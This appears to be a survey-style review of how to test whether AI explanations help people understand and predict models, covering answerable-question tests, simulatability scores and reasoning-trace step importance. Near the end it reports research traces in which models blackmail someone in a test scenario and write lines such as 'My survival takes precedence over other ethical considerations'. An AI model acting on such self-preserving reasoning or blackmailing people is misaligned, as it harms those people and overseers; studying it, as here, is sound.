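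To measure whether users understand an explanation, researchers need to include questions that users can't answer from it, with "cannot tell from this explanation" among the options. In an online study with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues used four questions that could be answered from the explanation and six that couldn't. People who saw only a chart of each fact's contribution to the score, with a brief note, got 68% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 29% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, people recognised 16%. A test with only answerable questions would have made these people look much better informed than they were.

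### Whether conversation corrects the mistake

Answering users' follow-up questions may not be enough to correct their misreading of an explanation. In the interviews, Xuan and colleagues let people question a chatbot that replied with whichever explanation contained the answer. People often got the information they wanted but still misread the original explanation, because the chatbot never told them they were misreading it.

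Xuan and colleagues then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. In the online study, one group used this chatbot, a second used a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had no chatbot. The researchers removed the chatbots before testing participants on new applicants.

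| Correct answers | No chatbot | Limits only | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contribution chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The correction worked, at least for a few minutes. People's scores rose on the answerable questions, where they should have fallen if the chatbots had merely taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the group without a chatbot about 10, so extra time could explain part of the chatbot groups' advantage. It can't explain why the full version did better than the one that only pointed out limits, since those two groups took almost equally long.

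It is less clear whether people learned to be cautious in general. The researchers had given the chatbot a list of the misreadings they saw in the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of information. Even then, users of the full version missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. No group in the online study used the ordinary question-answering chatbot, so the evidence that it fails comes only from nine interviews.

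The groups' scores differed widely, but their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly. People who heard only about the contribution chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, obtained a more favourable result for ordinary question-answering. Sixty people from outside AI research saw highlighted images explaining why an image classifier had recognised, say, a leopard. Twenty discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose, 20 used the general model it was based on, and 20 reread the material for 15 minutes. Averaged over the four types of explanation, test scores rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE and from 46% to 54% with the general model, but barely changed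 with rereading (45% to 47%).

This doesn't contradict the interviews, because the test measured something else. Participants saw explanations from three classifiers that had given identical answers and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Zhang and colleagues selected images for which the better classifiers had the more reasonable-looking explanations, so people passed if they learned what a reasonable explanation looks like. This skill is useful, but the test had no questions that couldn't be answered from the explanations, so it couldn't show whether conversation had stopped anyone from reading too much into them. The differences between explanation types are also uncertain, because each combination of chatbot and explanation type had only five participants.

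### Questions for the laptop shopper

For the one-line explanation "because of its battery life", a short test could consist of these three questions:

1. **What reason did the assistant give for recommending laptop A?** Longer battery life / lower price / larger screen / more memory / I don't know. All four reasons should be true of laptop A. Otherwise someone who has read only the specifications could rule out the false ones.
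2. **A friend asks why the assistant recommended laptop A. What would you tell her?** The answer earns a mark for battery life and loses half a mark if it includes a reason that the assistant didn't give. This question should come first and on its own screen, so that the shopper can't copy from the options above.
3. **Another shopper is comparing two different laptops. Will the assistant recommend the one with the longer battery life?** Yes / no / cannot tell from this explanation. The correct answer is "cannot tell", because the explanation covers one choice between two particular laptops.

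Some people will object to the answer key for the last question, because a reason normally suggests something about similar cases. A reader can sensibly expect the assistant to switch to laptop B if the two batteries were swapped, but how far that expectation should extend to other laptops and shoppers is a matter of judgement. Researchers could give such questions to several careful readers beforehand and drop any on which the readers disagree.

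"Did the assistant recommend laptop A because of its battery life?" would be a bad question. The wording gives away the answer, and a user who guessed would be right half the time. It is also unclear whether the question is about the explanation or the assistant's behaviour. The explanation gives battery life as the reason, but the order of the list actually decided the recommendation. A shopper who suspected this and answered "no" would be marked wrong despite being right about the assistant.

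The three good questions avoid this ambiguity because the researcher marks the answers only against the text. Full marks therefore show that a shopper understood the explanation, but not that the explanation was true. This limit also applies to longer explanations. Felder and colleagues do not claim that a reasoning trace accurately represents the processes inside the model. Their participants could find the line in DeepSeek-R1's trace that expressed confidence in its answer, but the model may have reached that answer much earlier, or for reasons that do not appear in the trace.

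## Asking users to predict the assistant's other answers

The assistant's stated reason, battery life, is more useful to the shopper if it helps him predict what the assistant will recommend next time. A prediction test scored against the assistant's actual behaviour checks whether it does.

### How the test works

The researcher first asks the assistant the original question and saves its answer and explanation. She then makes a follow-up case by changing part of the question, for instance giving laptop B an 18-hour battery while leaving it second in the list.

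The shopper makes two predictions about this case. For the first, he sees the original question, the assistant's answer and the follow-up case. For the second, he sees the explanation as well. The researcher then gives the follow-up case to the assistant and compares both predictions with its real answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

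where x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, x′ is the follow-up case, e is the explanation, and P is whoever makes the prediction. Only e differs between the two, so a change in accuracy should come from the explanation.

The first prediction is necessary because the shopper can base a prediction on the answer alone. Knowing that the assistant recommended A, he might well predict A again, and he would be right because A is still first in the list. Once he has read that battery life was the reason, he will probably switch to B and be wrong. Without the first prediction, the researcher would know that the shopper was wrong but not that the explanation had caused the error.

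The follow-up case also has to differ from the original question, because an explanation usually reveals the answer it explains. A user who reads "I recommend laptop A because of its battery life" can tell that the assistant recommended A without understanding the reason.

### Predicting the assistant, not the right answer

People asked to predict an assistant's answer can easily give their own instead. To prevent this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, called the model "the robot" and told participants to guess its answer even if they thought that answer was wrong or unreasonable. Participants also wrote a sentence or two about how they made each guess. The instructions gave "I think the correct answer is yes" as an example of what not to write.

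The distinction matters because models are right most of the time. If an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who knows the subject can predict 80% of its answers while ignoring its explanations. A person who follows the explanations closely but knows less might do worse. The two people will differ reliably only on questions the assistant gets wrong.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their models were right about 81% and 83% of the time on ordinary inputs, so a participant who always predicted the right answer would have scored about that well on those inputs, but would score only 50% on the test. However, the test makes the model look much less reliable than it is, so the scores don't measure how often people could predict it in everyday use.

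### Scoring the predictions

Simulatability gain is users' prediction accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If shoppers correctly predict 60% of an assistant's answers without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points.

Shoppers who already predict 95% correctly could not gain 10 points however good the explanations were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

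$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For the shoppers who went from 60% to 70%, NSG is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of their errors. A group that went from 90% to 95% would gain only 5 points but have a higher NSG, 0.50. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

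NSG is unstable when people already predict very well without the explanation. If their accuracy starts at 95%, two more correct predictions in a hundred raise NSG by 0.4. A score of 1 may also be impossible, because a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only about 0.78.

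*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures. The first, precision, is the share of correct predictions among the follow-up cases that the reader can settle from the explanation, where a prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer. If a reader can settle six of ten yes-or-no cases and gets five of those six right, precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the researcher makes the reader guess the other four and two guesses are right, accuracy across all ten cases is 70%. If the researcher instead counts "cannot tell" as a wrong answer, accuracy is 50%. Studies can therefore report very different scores for the same understanding, depending on how they score the cases a reader cannot settle.

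Precision also doesn't include a first round in which users predict the answers without seeing the explanation. It can therefore be high because the explanation was informative or because anyone would have predicted those answers without it.

The second measure, generality, is how much the cases that an explanation settles vary. It equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of these cases. Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. One divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share two of eight words, so their similarity is 0.25. If they were the only two cases, generality would be 0.75. This method treats "hard" and "difficult" as unrelated words, so it can count paraphrases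 as varied cases.

An explanation can be general without being precise. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, both its answers are correct, but the explanation has given the reader a false idea of how the model answers such questions.

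### An early test with people

Hase and Bansal tested simple classifiers rather than assistants. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the most influential features, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same.
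- The prototype method shows the most similar example that the model has learned.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that reverses the prediction.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the version with new inputs, they studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the version with edited inputs, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output for an edited copy, first without the explanation and then with it.

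| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The table shows the same 2,166 responses twice, grouped by subject in the first two columns and by version of the test in the last two. Average accuracy without explanations was 63% to 71%. Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, so these two are weak evidence that either method works. The other results are also weak evidence that the other methods fail, because the margins of error were 8 to 13 points.

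Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. But in the version with new inputs, participants also got a second look at the 16 examples, which could have helped by itself. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

An accurate explanation may not help users predict the model's answer to an edited input, because the explanation may not apply to that input. For example, the model classified a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and included other changes, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's condition applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave participants no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after participants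 had seen the explanations.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. These ratings did not reliably identify the explanations that helped. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income records was almost the same. The ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but researchers could not use them in place of the test.

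### Whether a model's answers match its explanations

Chen and colleagues applied the prediction test to ordinary-language explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of their work with people used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people don't commonly eat pork in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country.

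A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no. The explanation was coherent, and Chen and colleagues considered it factually correct, so a reader who checked every statement in it would still have made the wrong prediction.

To make follow-up cases like this one, the researchers gave each explanation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked them to write related questions that a reader could probably answer from it. The models wrote ten questions for each StrategyQA explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, followed from the explanation, and the researchers dropped the questions the explanation didn't settle, which left about 59%. For comparison, the researchers tried a program that edits the original question without using the explanation, and its questions were much less varied.

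People sometimes disagree about whether an explanation is enough to predict a model's answer to another question. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought they could infer from this whether the model would say that turtles can outlive sharks, since it evidently compares lifespans, but others thought they could not, since the explanation doesn't give a lifespan for turtles or sharks.

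Chen and colleagues reduced such disagreements by asking people what logically followed from the explanation. People had to rely on the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. For example, they could infer from "omnivores can use chopsticks" that the model would answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. But if the model wrongly classed pigs as herbivores, it could answer no without contradicting its explanation, and the researchers would still count the prediction as a failure.

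The annotators had to pass an entrance test, and three of them judged each question. Their agreement was only moderate even with these rules.

| Precision on StrategyQA | Reasoning before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Reasoning that a model wrote before its answer and justifications it wrote afterwards were about equally good guides to its behaviour, though one might expect the reasoning to be better. Precision was higher on a second task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to an online post, at 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 made the predictions for that task in place of people.

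Chen and colleagues call these scores low. A coin toss would have a precision of 50% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 80% here, and the score counts only cases where the reader thought the explanation settled the answer. The researchers also had people write explanations for their own answers and then answer follow-up questions. Precision was 91.5% for these explanations and 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples, so predictions were wrong about twice as often with GPT-4's explanations.

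The test could at least detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether people could have spotted the more precise explanations by reading them. Annotators rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and method. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Disagreement among annotators can't explain this result, because their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. The researchers infer that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

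All four explanations came from capable language models and were presumably fluent. The near-zero correlation means that people's preferences among such explanations did not predict precision. Plausibility could still help people reject an explanation that is obviously nonsense.

### Whether explanations help people predict GPT-4

Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the answers without the explanations, so they couldn't tell how much the explanations had helped. Hong and Roth added that step. They used GPT-4's answers to 50 StrategyQA questions and seven kinds of follow-up question. Their 28 volunteers were university students. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

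Language models wrote three of the seven kinds of follow-up question freely. For the other four, the researchers changed the original question by adding a condition meant to reverse the answer, adding one or two relevant facts, replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term, or replacing a word such as "all" with "some".

In both rounds, participants had to predict yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They could not choose "cannot tell".

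| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reversing condition | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity word | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

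Overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. NSG is therefore 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%, which means the explanations removed roughly one error in twenty. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38.

Each round had 700 predictions, 100 for each kind of question, so a two-point rise means about 14 more correct predictions. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) would be about 2.6 points, and the data would be compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. For a single kind of question, the standard error is between 5 and 7 points, so even the six-point gain with added facts could easily be due to chance.

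The predictions weren't independent, because each participant made many of them and both rounds used the same questions. This could make the true uncertainty larger or smaller. A better analysis would count how many predictions changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. Participants always saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for some of the changes in accuracy and confidence.

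Hong and Roth write in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. They describe the human gains as "modest and uneven" in their results section, and they acknowledge that the sample gave them limited power to detect small effects. The wording in the results section is closer to the evidence, because this study can't distinguish a small benefit to people from none.

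Participants' notes suggest how explanations could help in some cases and hurt in others. People did well when a follow-up question depended on something the explanation mentioned, because they could apply the same criterion. They were stuck when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't address. One participant wrote that the explanation depended on all conditions aligning, and was unsure whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 once a condition had changed. Others abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

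Hong and Roth also gave the test to two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, and their accuracy rose far more, by about 31 and 15 points on average. But the models could decline to answer, which the researchers counted as wrong. The explanations led the models to answer more often, which raised their scores even when the answers they gave were hardly more accurate.

For example, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to the questions that GPT-4 had written. After reading explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering, GPT-4.1 made a prediction in 91% of cases, up from about 75%, and 89% of those predictions were right, up from 84%. Its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, and about three quarters of that rise came from answering more often. People had to answer every time, so their scores could not rise this way.

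The model predictors matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators followed strict rules about what an explanation implied. A model may be better at applying such rules than at imitating the guesses of ordinary readers.

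### How follow-up cases distort the scores

The table above shows that the choice of follow-up questions affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. People predicted 82% of answers correctly when only a quantity word had changed, and 36% when the question contained a reversing condition.

Some questions are so close to the original that almost anyone can predict the answer. A test made up of these near-paraphrases will produce high accuracy and almost no gain, however good the explanations are. Several participants in Hong and Roth's study wrote that the explanation merely supported what they already thought. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on questions with added facts, getting about 80% right without GPT-4's explanations and only a percentage point or two more with them.

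People can also score well just by repeating the model's first answer. Across Hong and Roth's full set of questions, the model changed its answer in only 35% of cases with added facts, and in about 40% of cases with a replaced term or a changed quantity word. Someone who always repeated the first answer would therefore have been right about 65% of the time on the first kind of question and 60% on the other two. For the remaining kinds, the model changed its answer about half the time, so repeating the first answer would have been right roughly 50% of the time. People in the study did best on the three kinds of question where repeating the first answer works best. Some of them wrote that they expected the same answer because the question was so similar.

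Repeating the answer doesn't explain all the results. Without explanations, participants were right about reversing conditions only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One such question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. Perhaps people expected the new condition to change GPT-4's answer more often than it did.

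To prevent people from scoring well by repeating the model's first answer, researchers can make sure that the answer changes in half of the follow-up cases, as Hase and Bansal did. They could also report the score someone would get by always repeating that answer, so that readers can compare people's accuracy with it.

A follow-up question can also depend on facts missing from the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader knows that the model compares weights, but not what weight it would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction may only mean that the reader's estimate of the bill's weight differs from the model's.

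It is hard to choose how different a follow-up case should be from the original. If it is too similar, users can predict the answer without the explanation, and if it is too different, the explanation doesn't help them. Changing only one thing at a time also has a drawback, because the assistant may treat two changes together differently from either one alone. A user might correctly predict that the assistant would accept a heavier laptop or a more expensive one, but not know whether it would accept a laptop that was both.

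Automatic editing can also produce examples that nobody would encounter in practice. One of Hase and Bansal's film sentences became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". They kept such sentences because the model still has to respond to them, but predicting its response to garbled text may have little to do with understanding its response to real reviews.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids many of these problems by using pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. For example, two patients in a heart-disease dataset might differ only in age and type of chest pain. One serves as the original input and the other as the follow-up case. The selection mixes cases with different correct answers. When models made the predictions, explanations from all 18 models the study tested improved those predictions. The method is harder to apply to a general assistant,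 because users' requests don't come as tables with a fixed set of features.

### Predicting open-ended answers

Assistants often reply with several paragraphs, and a user might predict what these will contain, though not word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke each explanation into separate items and checked how many of them the model's next answer reflected.

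For news summaries, one item in an explanation might be that a summary should include the key event. If the follow-up article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader would expect the summary to mention the ceremony. If four of an explanation's five items appear in the summary, precision is 0.8. The researchers used a follow-up article only if it contained material for every item in the explanation.

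They also tested medical suggestions, using questions from a Taiwanese health website. Each explanation links details about the patient, such as frequent sneezing for more than three months, to suggestions about what to do. A follow-up case is usable only if the new patient has all of those details, and precision is the share of the suggestions that the model repeats for that patient.

| GPT-4 Turbo | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
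|---|---|---|
| Usable follow-up cases | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly into items | 96% | 57% |
| Generality, reasoning before the answer | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation after the answer | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Precision, reasoning before the answer | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after the answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The explanations were much more useful for predicting summaries than for predicting medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think this may be because one new detail can change medical advice completely. For example, someone who has chest pain during exercise might be advised to train less hard. If they also mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer would give the user no reason to expect the second.

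Part of the difference comes from the study's design. The researchers told the model to write abstract explanations for summaries and detailed ones for medical suggestions, which would especially affect generality. An abstract item is also easy to satisfy, since almost any competent summary includes the key event, and a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo also made many mistakes when it split the medical explanations into items. To check the scoring, the researchers had the model write new answers from its original explanations, and precision was then 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's behavior rather than a fault in the method.

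The study had six student annotators compare the items with the new inputs and new answers, instead of asking people to predict the answers as a real prediction test would. The scores therefore describe an ideal reader who draws every expected inference. They measure how well the explanations matched the model's later answers, but not whether a patient would have understood them.

Another way to handle open-ended answers is to have the predictor judge yes-or-no claims about what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with models as predictors and explanations of unusual behaviour or mistakes. The explanations did not help the predictors overall for either of the two models studied. Training those two models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the trained models gave confident, detailed and often wrong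 descriptions of what would change their behaviour.

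## Asking users which reasoning steps mattered

A shopper could predict an assistant's recommendations well and still not know how it arrives at them. If the assistant shows its reasoning trace, researchers can ask him which steps mattered. Felder and colleagues similarly asked people to find the step where a model became confident, but they took the correct answer from the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took the correct answer from the model's behaviour by deleting a sentence from a trace and checking whether the model then wrote something different.

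### How the test works

Each sentence of the trace counts as one step. The researchers pick a later sentence, the target, and delete one of the sentences before it. They give the model the original problem and the remaining sentences before the target, and let it write the next sentence. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the target, the deleted sentence influenced the target.

In symbols, sentence $s_c$ influences the target $s_t$ if and only if

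$$M(q, E) \not\approx M(q, E \setminus \{s_c\}) \qquad (c < t-1)$$

Here q is the problem, E is all the sentences before the target, in order, and M is the next sentence the model writes. $E \setminus \{s_c\}$ is the same text without sentence c, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The condition c < t − 1 excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if it were deleted.

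Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same text can lead to different sentences. Levy and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable next word, so any change in the target must come from the deletion.

Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a scale up to 10. A rating of 2 or lower meant the target had changed, and a rating of 8 or higher meant it had not. The researchers left out cases with ratings in between. They reviewed 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

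In each question, participants saw a problem and the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four influenced the target, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. A program chose 50 questions from a larger pool, balancing them across the four positions of the correct answer, the two models and the problems.

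### The sprint question

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres that makes. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options, in the order they appear in the trace, are:

- **A.** An opening remark that James is doing sprints.
- **B.** A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
- **C.** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
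- **D.** "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. When the researchers delete it, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find", so the model starts looking for a quantity instead of stating another fact. B is tempting because it contains the number in the target, but the number is also in the problem, which the model can still read after the researchers delete B.

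A reader who uses that hint well will look for the sentence that led the model to list facts. Sentence C fits, but D fits at least as well, and the text doesn't show which of them mattered.

Levy and colleagues also published eight questions on which at least half of the participants chose the same option. Most people were right on four and wrong on four. Three of the eight show how differently the test can turn out:

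| Target sentence | Most common choice | Influential sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | "That leaves 20 - 4 = 16 students remaining." | The same sentence |
| "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
| "Wait, is that right?" | "So, 60% of $5 is 0.6 * 5 = $3." | "Okay, let's see." |

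In the question about students, people could follow the arithmetic. In the question about sheep, the sentence they chose made no difference, probably because the trace repeats it just before the target. An attentive reader might have noticed the repetition. In the last question, the trace expresses doubt about the calculation only if it opened with "Okay, let's see" 17 sentences earlier, and people had no apparent way to know this.

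In all eight questions, the most common choice was a sentence with a number or quantity in it. Choosing such sentences works when the model is using a figure from an earlier line, but fails when the influential sentence is something like "Okay, let's see".

### What people scored

The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They earned about £11 for the hour, plus up to £5 for a high score. The traces came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 grade-school maths problems that both models solved correctly.

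On average, participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had a technical background, had a master's degree, used AI often, or already knew about reasoning traces did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and spending longer didn't help. Those who expected to do well also scored no higher, which is another reason to be cautious about users' ratings of how comprehensible a trace is.

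Taking a vote among participants barely helped. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of those 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that would be 10.5 questions, so the 40% in the results section is more likely to be right.

The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's. Guessing would have averaged about 25% on both, and with 80 participants, 20.9% is too far below that to be chance. Something about the Qwen3 questions must have drawn people towards wrong options. The votes are even better evidence of this, because half the group chose the same wrong option in 15 questions, which would almost never happen if people were guessing.

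It is less certain that Qwen3's traces are misleading in general. Only about half of the 50 questions came from Qwen3, so a few very misleading ones could have pulled the average below 25%. The two models' questions also had different targets and options, and DeepSeek-R1's may just have been easier.

### Whether the deleted sentence really mattered

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, but it also hides how strong an influence was. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting its next sentence with "Wait" and a 49% chance of starting it with "Therefore". At temperature 0 it always writes "Wait". A deletion that lowers the chance of "Wait" by two points will produce a different sentence, while one that cuts a 95% chance to 60% will have no visible effect. Some of the influential sentences in the test, perhaps including "Okay, let's see", may have changed the output only because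 two options were about equally likely, in which case almost any deletion could have changed it.

If so, no reader could have answered those questions from the text. Levy and colleagues did not estimate the best possible score, so we don't know how much of the gap between 29% and 100% comes from people misreading the trace.

A sentence can also seem unimportant when the model did use the fact it states. If that fact appears twice in the trace or the problem, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged. Participants who chose the repeated sentence about Charleston's sheep were wrong about the effect of deleting it, but they were right that the model needed the fact.

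Most importantly, the test measures the effect on one sentence, not on the final answer. With "let me break this down step by step" deleted, the model might mention the 60 metres two sentences later and reach the same total. These problems were easy for both models, so most deletions probably made no difference to the answer.

### Steps that change the final answer

To find the steps an answer depends on, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model rewrite everything that follows. They used 20 traces in which a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model attempted hard maths problems. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh. They then compared the final answers:

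$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

$A_{S_i}$ stands for the answers with the original sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answers with a replacement, $T_i$. The formula counts only replacements that differ in meaning. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if both sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different.

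Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. From that point, far more of the continuations reached the correct answer, 19. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses the effect of this decision because the model has to answer before it has done the conversion.

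Replacing a sentence once may not be enough, because models often return to the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept generating new text until the idea no longer reappeared. They applied this to traces from four models in a test scenario where the model ends up blackmailing someone. Some of these traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would probably take as the motive.

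When the researchers replaced a sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. After they removed each idea completely, sentences that planned the blackmail had the most effect, and those about survival had almost none. The survival sentences were also the easiest to remove.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tackled repetition in another way. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their help. The score is the average size of the two effects:

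$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\text{ATE}_{\text{nec}}| + |\text{ATE}_{\text{suf}}|\right)$$

A step that repeats an earlier result will have little effect while that result is intact, but may have a large effect when it isn't. Even when scores allowed for this, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less on a set of maths problems, meaning that each moved the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative, and found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of a trace didn't reduce accuracy much. But their method makes the model answer immediately, so it may undervalue planning steps for the reason Bogdan and colleagues identified.

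### Whether the text reveals these steps

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The researchers estimated that chance from 50 continuations at each step. They counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

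By this standard, only 1.8% of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were consequential. Traces for easy problems were less likely to contain a consequential step. The easiest problems came from GSM8K, which Levy and colleagues also used, and their models were larger and solved every problem they were given. So probably very few of the "influential" sentences in their test affected the answer.

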